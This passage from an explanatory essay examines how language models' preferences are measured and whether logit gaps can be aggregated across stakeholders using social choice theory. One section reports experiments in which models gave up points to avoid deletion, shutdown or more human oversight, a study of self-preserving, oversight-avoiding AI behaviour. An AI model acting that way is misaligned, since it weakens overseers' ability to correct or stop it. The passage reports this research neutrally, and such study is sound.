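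The link was much weaker when the models had a task to perform. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that correct answers would win money for a certain recipient. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One of these scored 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A third model was less accurate for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no significant relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, including computer security challenges, Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no significant difference, but they warn that they had too few runs to detect a small one.

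Preferences can also affect a choice when the user asks the model to ignore them. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities for a group of friends. Across 100 activities, how often a model picked an activity correlated with its own rating of the activity at 0.82 for GPT-5.5 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8, both at a high reasoning setting. For Claude, ratings of how good each activity would be for the user explained the picks better, so it may have been trying to help.

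When the models had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation disappeared in all of them. So the preferences influenced a model's choice when it had to choose randomly on its own, but weren't strong enough to make it override a fair coin.

### Giving up a point to avoid shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether eight models would give up points in a game to avoid or gain something else. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and the prompt gave maximising points as the goal. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought an unwelcome consequence, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion. The consequence's intensity ranged from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that nothing would happen. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at every intensity.

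Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice. For these, Mikaelson and colleagues calculated a switching point, the intensity at which the model would pick 3 half the time. The table shows three of the more responsive models:

| Consequence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power | 2.27 | 6.58 | 1.42 |
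| Restricted capabilities | 6.30 | 5.15 | 4.58 |
| Human oversight | 7.34 | 8.45 | 3.83 |
| Deletion | 3.89 | 1.05 | 4.50 |
| Shutdown | −5.56 | 0.49 | 2.99 |

The choice between 2 and 3 always puts one point at stake. A switching point therefore shows how intense a consequence has to be before avoiding it is worth a point, but not how many points a model would give up to avoid deletion. We also can't compare the rows, because a 5 for deletion doesn't mean the same thing as a 5 for computing power. To test magnitude, a researcher would need to vary the number of points at stake and compare the results with a separate measure of how much the model disliked each consequence.

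GPT-4o's figure for shutdown is negative. According to the fitted curve, the model would pick 3 only about 10% of the time even at intensity 0, when no shutdown would follow. It seems to have reacted more to the mention of shutdown than to its intensity.

Mikaelson and colleagues also applied a stricter test of coherence, which only 5 of the 48 combinations (10.4%) passed. To pass, a model's choices had to change substantially as intensity rose, either gradually or in a clean switch, and the share of its main choice could never move in the wrong direction. With 50 answers at each intensity, a single stray answer can break that rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to restricted capabilities ranged from 0% to 100%, but counted as only a weak tradeoff because the pattern was irregular. The 10.4% figure may therefore understate how often models responded sensibly to intensity.

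A model that always picks 3 may be indifferent to deletion, may not believe the threat, or may simply be following the prompt, which told it to pick 3. A model might also avoid 3 because being shut down would stop it from earning points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the round was the last, which should remove that reason for avoiding shutdown. The models' choices didn't fit a purely strategic explanation.

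### Paying more for a hotel room

Money gives a finer measure of sacrifice than a single point. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, three models chose between hotel rooms for a user in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the cancellation terms and access to a club with breakfast and cocktails, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The table shows what the models' choices imply they would pay for three of the features, in Hong Kong dollars, next to estimates that Masiero and colleagues published in 2015 for human guests:

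| Feature | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

These figures are magnitudes, because they show how much of the user's money a model would trade for each feature. But they come from the same choices they describe, so they don't show whether a preference measured another way would predict the price. With a new set of 240 pairs, the prices stayed about the same for Gemini but changed more for the other two models, especially Llama.

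The way a feature was described greatly affected how much the models would pay for it. Leaving out the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved what each model would pay for club access. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the view and more than quadrupled what the other two would pay. People might also pay more for a view that sounds better, but the models would pay less for club access even though the prompt didn't say that the club offered any less.

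The largest prices are extrapolations. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything, the estimate for Gemini was HK$92,562 a night for the club. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no choice directly tested a sum that large. The estimate is so high because the calculation divides by the effect of price, which was close to zero when the company was paying. Llama's HK$1,874 in the table also exceeds the largest price difference between rooms.

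### Stated and revealed costs of a wrong diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closer to comparing two measures of magnitude. They described patients to four models and asked each model to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill and the relative weight the model would give each kind of mistake.

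Suppose a missed illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability of illness. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose the illness when

p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r)

If a model states that r is 9, it should diagnose the illness whenever p is above 10%. If it actually waits until p exceeds 20%, its decisions imply that r is only 4. Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratios between these implied costs with a logit model. They then calculated how often each set of costs led to the decision the model had made:

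| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly, and they often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a low cost of deferral easily reproduces. But the stated costs would also have predicted the decisions well if they had described the models' real tradeoffs.

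Predicting something new is a better test of the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much this would improve the models' decisions, judged by those costs. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56, so here a measured tradeoff helps to predict the size of a later change in behaviour.

However, the tradeoffs changed when the prompt supplied the correct probability of illness instead, and the predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26. Stating a probability made the models more likely to decide rather than defer, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. A cost ratio measured without a stated probability may therefore not apply once the doctor's software provides one.

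### Choosing a room to visit

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked several of Anthropic's models what they would like to talk about, repeating the question 100 times in each of three wordings for each model. They then filled one room of a virtual building with letters on the model's favourite topics and three others with coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. After touring all four rooms, the model could move around and read letters as it liked. In later sessions, some choices brought costs or rewards.

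Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. The correlations test whether models favour the kinds of letter for which they stated a preference. Adding costs brings the experiment closer to testing how strong those preferences are, but such a test would also require raising the cost of the favourite room until the model left, and comparing that cost with a separate measure of the strength of its preference for the topics.

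The building has one advantage over a single question, because a model makes many choices there and can later choose differently. But those choices aren't independent, since every prompt included the model's recent actions and its first impressions of the rooms. A model that began by reading about its favourite topic might have continued partly because the prompt showed it had already been doing so.

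### Looking for preferences inside the network

A preference that affects many kinds of behaviour should be reflected in the model's activations. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a search for such a representation. The researchers first fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, and found that it strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. The utilities correlated at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to predict each task's utility.

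A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it to choose. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model processes one of the options. If the model then picks that option more often, the direction has a causal effect on its choices.

Even that would only be evidence about what the model chooses, not how strongly it prefers it. Steering might make the model value an option more, or it might only make the model more likely to name it. To distinguish these, a researcher could steer the model towards a task and check whether it also gives up more points to do that task. To test magnitude, she could vary the amount of steering and compare the change in the probe's output with the change in how many points the model gives up.

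### Testing the logit gap itself

The experiments on effort, advice and sacrifice all measure preferences using ratings, counts of answers or utilities fitted to choices. None of them compares a logit gap with how much a model will give up, so they provide only indirect evidence about logit gaps.

A researcher could make that comparison with an open-weight model. Suppose a prompt asks the model to choose between several changes to a piece of work and "no change". The logit for a better title is 1 higher than the logit for "no change", and the logit for a better ending is 2 higher. Both gaps share a scale factor because they come from the same prompt. In a separate game, the researcher offers the model points to go without each improvement, and raises the offer until the logits for accepting and refusing are equal.

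If the model gives up the title for 10 points and the ending for 20, the original gaps have predicted the ratio of the two sacrifices, provided every point counts equally. If it gives up the ending for 12 points instead, the gaps have predicted only the order. With more improvements, the researcher could plot points against logits and check whether the result is a straight line. She could then reword the menu and repeat the test, since a gap that predicts the sacrifice under only one wording would be of little use under others.

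## Can gaps be added up across stakeholders?

Suppose an open-weight model passed the test with points, always sacrificing twice as much when the logit gap was twice as large. A town choosing between a park and a library still couldn't simply add up its residents' gaps. The test compares one chooser's gaps with each other, but adding gaps across people also requires that a gap of one logit represent the same amount of benefit to each person.

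Imagine that three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each have an AI agent built on a different model. The gap between the park (A) and the library (B) is +3 for Ana's agent and −1 for each of the others. The gaps add up to +1, which favours the park. But suppose the scale factor κ, the number of logits per unit of value, is three times as large in Ana's model:

| Resident | Logit gap, A minus B | Logits per unit of value | Difference in value |
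|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | | −1 |

The corrected total is −1, which favours the library. A factor of three is modest, since κ differed by a factor of up to 38 among the open-weight models in the portfolio study.

The town could instead ask a single model to answer as each resident in turn. Or a developer could train one model on many residents' judgments, so that training combines their preferences before anyone reads a logit. Using a single model removes the differences between models, but it doesn't by itself make Ana's gains comparable with Ben's.

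### A common unit without a common zero

A utilitarian planner chooses the option with the highest total utility, W = Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of person i. Suppose we replace each uᵢ with a·uᵢ + bᵢ, where the positive number a is the same for everyone but each person has their own constant bᵢ. Then

W′(A) − W′(B) = a × (W(A) − W(B))

because each bᵢ appears in both totals and cancels. The planner therefore needs everyone's utilities to have the same unit, but not the same zero. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) states the same condition: comparisons between one person's gain and another's survive affine changes that share a multiplier.

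If the multiplier differs between people, the total can change sign. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example with two groups. In the first, 90% of people gain 1 from a proposal and 10% lose 1. In the second, 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1. The two group averages add up to 0.4, so the proposal should go ahead. If everyone in the second group cares three times as much, the sum becomes −0.4. Nobody would choose differently, so no data on their choices could show which sum is right.

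In the 1970s Amartya Sen began to classify what a planner may compare between people, and Kevin Roberts extended the work in 1980. The main cases are:

| What the planner may compare | Changes to the utilities that make no difference | A rule the planner can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor differences | Each person has their own unit and zero | Majority vote |
| Levels only | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Help whoever is worst off |
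| Differences only | The same unit, but each person has their own zero | Highest total |
| Both | The same unit and the same zero | Either of the last two |

Nebel (2024) explains why economists want interpersonal comparisons. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but some methods can meet them if they also use interpersonal comparisons.

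The level of a logit can't be compared across stakeholders, because each prompt's logits include an arbitrary constant. A planner therefore can't identify the worst-off resident by looking for the lowest logit. These constants cancel out of each gap, so the only difficulty in adding gaps is whether a unit of logit represents the same strength of preference for every stakeholder.

Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Karni and Weymark (2024) quote this remark with approval in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. Robbins concluded that defenders of the assumption should present it as an ethical one, not that they should abandon it.

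### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems at first to provide what Robbins thought impossible. In Karni and Weymark's version, it assumes that:

- each person, and the planner, obeys the axioms for choices among lotteries;
- the planner ranks one lottery at least as high as another if everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it;
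- for each person, there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual lottery-based utilities:

v₀ = Σ wᵢvᵢ + c

Every weight wᵢ is positive, and c is a constant. This is a striking result, because none of the assumptions mentions adding anything up.

However, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. If the three agents' logits were lottery-based utilities, a planner with weights of 1, 1 and 1 would choose the park, and a planner with weights of 1/3, 1 and 1 would choose the library. Both planners satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a planner who has an equal chance of becoming any of the people affected. But equal weights treat people equally only if their utilities share a unit. Multiplying Ana's utilities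 by three while keeping her weight at 1 has the same effect as tripling her weight.

Sen and Weymark's criticism, that lottery-based utility may not measure well-being, would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights. Dev's choices among lotteries put $25 halfway between $0 and $100, so Harsanyi's sum counts raising him from $0 to $25 as much as raising him from $25 to $100. Dev himself says the second change is three times as large. A planner who maximises the weighted sum may therefore not be maximising well-being.

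Nobody has shown that logits match lottery-based utilities, so the theorem may not apply to them at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Agents built on different models may not agree about them.

### Looking for an outside thing

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that we lack an "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out that a planner must be able to add such a thing to any option, and that each unit of it must raise everyone's utility by 1, whatever else the option contains. Money qualifies if an extra dollar always adds the same amount to each person's utility.

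The three agents could use money in this way. Suppose closing the gap takes a payment of $300 for Ana's agent and $200 for each of the others. The total is then 300 − 200 − 200 = −$100, so the library wins. Each model's scale factor cancels, as it does in any exchange rate. But if Ana is rich and Ben is poor, $300 may matter less to her than $200 does to him, so adding up dollars tends to favour the rich.

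Caradonna and Raines offer a test of when a planner can justify treating differences in utility as if they were on one scale. They don't claim that people who share a unit get the same satisfaction from it. They also show how much the choice of unit matters. For people who obey the lottery axioms, Harsanyi's sum, a rule that gives everyone the same range, and a rule that multiplies utilities together are all sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit. When several units pass the test, a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose among them.

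### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them. Karni and Weymark interpret differences on this scale as strengths of preference. If Ana values the park as much as an 80% chance of her best outcome (and otherwise her worst), and the library as much as a 50% chance, her preference for the park over the library has a strength of 0.3. They add one condition to Harsanyi's, that society should be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They prove that these conditions together give everyone a weight of 1.

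The rule works well for logits in one respect: κ cancels, because it multiplies both a person's gap and their range. But the rule gives a resident who barely cares about anything on the list the same range as one who could lose her home. Karni and Weymark accept that their rule treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. They call this a normative judgment, which is the kind of honesty Robbins asked for.

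The range also depends on which options are on the list. In a forced choice between two options, every gap becomes +1 or −1, so the sum is just a majority vote and all information about strength disappears. For the three residents the total is −1, and the library wins. Now suppose someone adds a rubbish dump, which all three rank last, though Ben and Chloe live next to the site:

| Resident | Park | Library | Dump | Range | Park minus library, divided by range |
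|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | +0.75 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −9 | 10 | −0.10 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | −9 | 10 | −0.10 |

The total is now +0.55, and the park wins. An official could therefore change the outcome by listing an option that nobody wants. Fixing the list in advance would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide what goes on it.

Another method is to divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone has the same variance. Whitfill and Slocum did this with their labelers' dollar amounts. The standard deviation uses every option on the list, not only the best and worst. Suppose Dana gives five options scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while Eli gives them 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0. Both have a range of 10, so relative utilitarianism produces a tie between the first option and the second. The standard deviations are 4 for Dana and 4.9 for Eli, so her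 gap of 10 becomes 2.5 and his becomes 2.0, and the first option wins. Dana gets more influence because she is indifferent among more of the options, which is hard to justify. Like relative utilitarianism, this method depends on which options are listed, and it becomes a majority vote when there are only two.

### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that comes closer to a logit. He wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. A 75% chance means log-odds of log 3, or about 1.1. So if we apply the same threshold to choices and sample at temperature 1, one just-noticeable difference is 1.1 logits, whatever κ is. Ana's gap of 3 is 2.7 such differences, and Ben's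 and Chloe's gaps are 0.9 each. The park wins by 0.9 just-noticeable differences, and it also wins when we add the raw logits.

On this view, correcting for κ at the start was a mistake. A larger κ means that Ana's agent distinguishes more finely between the options, which is what Edgeworth's unit is supposed to count. The best defense of adding raw logit gaps is probably that they are just-noticeable differences.

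Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give the idea a modern foundation. They start from an example of Luce's, in which nobody can taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, although many grains together are obvious. Person i therefore strictly prefers x to y only if

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ

where δᵢ is that person's threshold. Their main axiom concerns changes that affect one person's share and leave everyone else's as it was. Society should then prefer one allocation to the other exactly when the affected person does. If she can't tell the difference, it doesn't matter to society either. They prove that a society that follows this axiom adds up utilities after dividing each person's by δᵢ, at least among allocations that lie a whole number of noticeable steps apart for everyone.

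Much of the method's appeal comes from examples. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the door, while other drivers may not, so the near space should go to the disabled driver. A poor person notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does, which supports progressive taxation. The method also appeals because it compares only differences, so it doesn't assume that misery or bliss is the same for everyone.

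Argenziano and Gilboa also present the main objection. Two people are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur gets the fine bottle because he can notice many differences between the two and the other person can't, perhaps because the connoisseur was rich enough to train his palate. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that taste can develop. Giving the novice some fine wine now may be better for society in the long run, because two people could then enjoy it. This reply works only if the novice can learn and there will be more wine, so it doesn't help someone whose perception is permanently dulled or a town that makes its choice only once.

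A more general problem is that people can notice differences that hardly matter to them. The traveller chose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone with log-odds of 5, but Paris over Rome with log-odds of 0.5. If we count noticeable differences, her preference for the extra dollar outweighs the combined preferences of nine people who feel as she does about the two cities.

A person's 75% threshold at least measures that person's sensitivity. When a language model acts as the person's agent, the threshold depends instead on the software's settings, because the noise in the model's answers comes from sampling. If Ben's provider halves the temperature, the number of noticeable differences between his options doubles. A developer could also increase a client's influence by training the client's agent with a smaller KL coefficient. Before sampling there is no noise, so a program that reads the logits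 can detect any gap the computer can represent.

### One model answering for everyone

If the town asks one model to answer as each resident, all the gaps come from the same network at the same temperature. But κ may still vary, because the prompt changes with each resident. In the portfolio study, one change of wording lowered κ for Qwen 3 (8B) by 40%, even though the options stayed the same.

The gap may also measure how predictable someone is. Suppose the model reads that Ana runs every morning and has two dogs, but learns only Ben's age. It might give an 88% chance that Ana prefers the park, a gap of 2, and a 57% chance that Ben prefers the library, a gap of about 0.3. If the gaps are added, Ana has nearly seven times as much influence as Ben, even though he may need the library's computers to look for work. Adding gaps therefore gives little weight to people whose descriptions are short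 or uninformative.

Small biases also add up. If the label or position of the park adds 0.1 to every gap, a sum over 1,000 simulated residents includes 100 logits of bias unrelated to anyone's preferences. Running each prompt in both orders would remove most of this bias.

Even if the researcher solves all these problems and the model predicts every resident's choice perfectly, it could still have learned no common scale for comparing one resident's gain with another's. Predicting that Ben will choose the library requires only information about which option he prefers. He would make the same choice if everything at stake mattered ten times as much to him.

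A more direct method would be to ask the model to judge between residents. A researcher could offer it a choice between a park for Ana and longer library hours for Ben, and vary the hours until the logit gap is zero. Economists have a similar approach to Harsanyi's weights. Karni and Weymark describe work by Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo in which a social observer's choices reveal how that observer converts one person's utility into another's. Karni and Weymark point out that the weights still depend on which utility functions represent the individuals.

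The single model would then supply a shared scale, but that scale would reflect what the model's training led it to treat as a fair trade between Ana and Ben, which neither of them may accept. The scale may also be unstable, since Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates between outcomes shift with the task the model is doing. One advantage of asking openly over adding simulated gaps is that the residents can read the trade and object to it.

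### One model trained on many raters

When a developer fits one reward model to comparisons from many people, the fitting adds their preferences together. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer from the set. This is the Borda count, a voting method that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

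Halpern and colleagues also prove that win rates can fail to show who gains more. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer answer B by 5 units, and each rater chooses according to a logit rule. A rater in the first group picks A 73% of the time and one in the second group less than 1% of the time, so A wins 51% of the comparisons. But B is better by 0.8 units on average (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1). The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a preference's effect on the win rate grows more slowly than its strength.

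The fitted reward for A is then 0.055 higher than the reward for B. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, reward training would add 55 logits to the gap in favour of A, even though A is the worse answer by the raters' average. The gap in the trained model is not a sum or an average of the raters' gaps, and its size doesn't show how much they disagreed.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the different types of rater. A developer could then choose how to combine the types' preferences instead of accepting the rule built into the loss function.

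Real reward models have less freedom than the theorem assumes, because one set of parameters must score every answer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) builds on proofs that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. The paper's alternative to the usual fitting method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16% on a dataset of human judgments.

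### Rankings, normalised weights and agreements

One response is to ignore the sizes of preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers an AI system that must follow one policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, on behalf of people with different rewards. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change that person's favourite policy, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward across everyone. The paper therefore uses only each person's ranking of the possible policies. In its version of the Borda count, a policy scores 0.9 for a person who ranks it above 90% of the alternatives, and the policy with the highest total score wins.

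Rankings keep an arbitrary scale factor from affecting the result, so Ana can't gain influence just because her agent happens to have large logits. But they also keep her from gaining influence when she has more at stake. In a choice between two options, two people who slightly prefer one will always outvote one person who overwhelmingly prefers the other.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, keep the sizes of people's preferences and normalise them. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as more years of life gained or fewer deaths on the waiting list. From about 40 comparisons per person, they estimated the weight each participant gave to six objectives. They scaled each person's weights so that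 the squares added up to 1, then averaged them across participants. In the published results, where the weights themselves add up to 1, life years gained received 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance hearts travel 0.04.

The scaling gives participants who care a great deal about transplants no more influence than those who care little. The participants' answers also don't determine which scaling to use. Zilberstein and colleagues note that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1 before averaging. For example, one person might care only about life years, with weights of 1 for life years and 0 for fairness, while another cares about both equally. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so life years count three times as much as fairness. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the second person's weights are both 0.71 and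 the averages are 0.85 and 0.35, so life years count only 2.4 times as much.

The choice of normalisation hardly affects the study's main result. In simulations with historical data, a policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current US policy. The trained policy did better on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance, so any weights that put little on distance would favour it. Normalisation matters more in the comparison with a simpler policy, which always picks the patient who would gain the most life years and scored 92%. The simpler policy did slightly better than the trained one on life years and worse on access for disadvantaged patients, so a different normalisation could narrow or reverse the trained policy's lead.

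Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of maximising everyone's combined preferences. They point out that a single person may be unable to compare some options, which makes comparisons between people harder still. They still accept some comparisons between people. For example, if one person's refusal to wear a mask makes someone else severely ill, they think the illness should count for more than the inconvenience of wearing the mask. But they argue that each such comparison needs an ethical justification, which utility theory can't provide.

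They propose that AI systems follow norms that the affected people negotiate, or would agree to under fair conditions. For example, writers might be able to veto copying of their work even if most users would enjoy the copies. People may find it easier to agree on such a rule than on a scale for comparing everyone's gains. Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree to vote, take turns, or build the library and compensate Ana. If they want to count strength of preference, they could agree on a unit before their agents report any gaps, when none of them knows whom the unit will favour.
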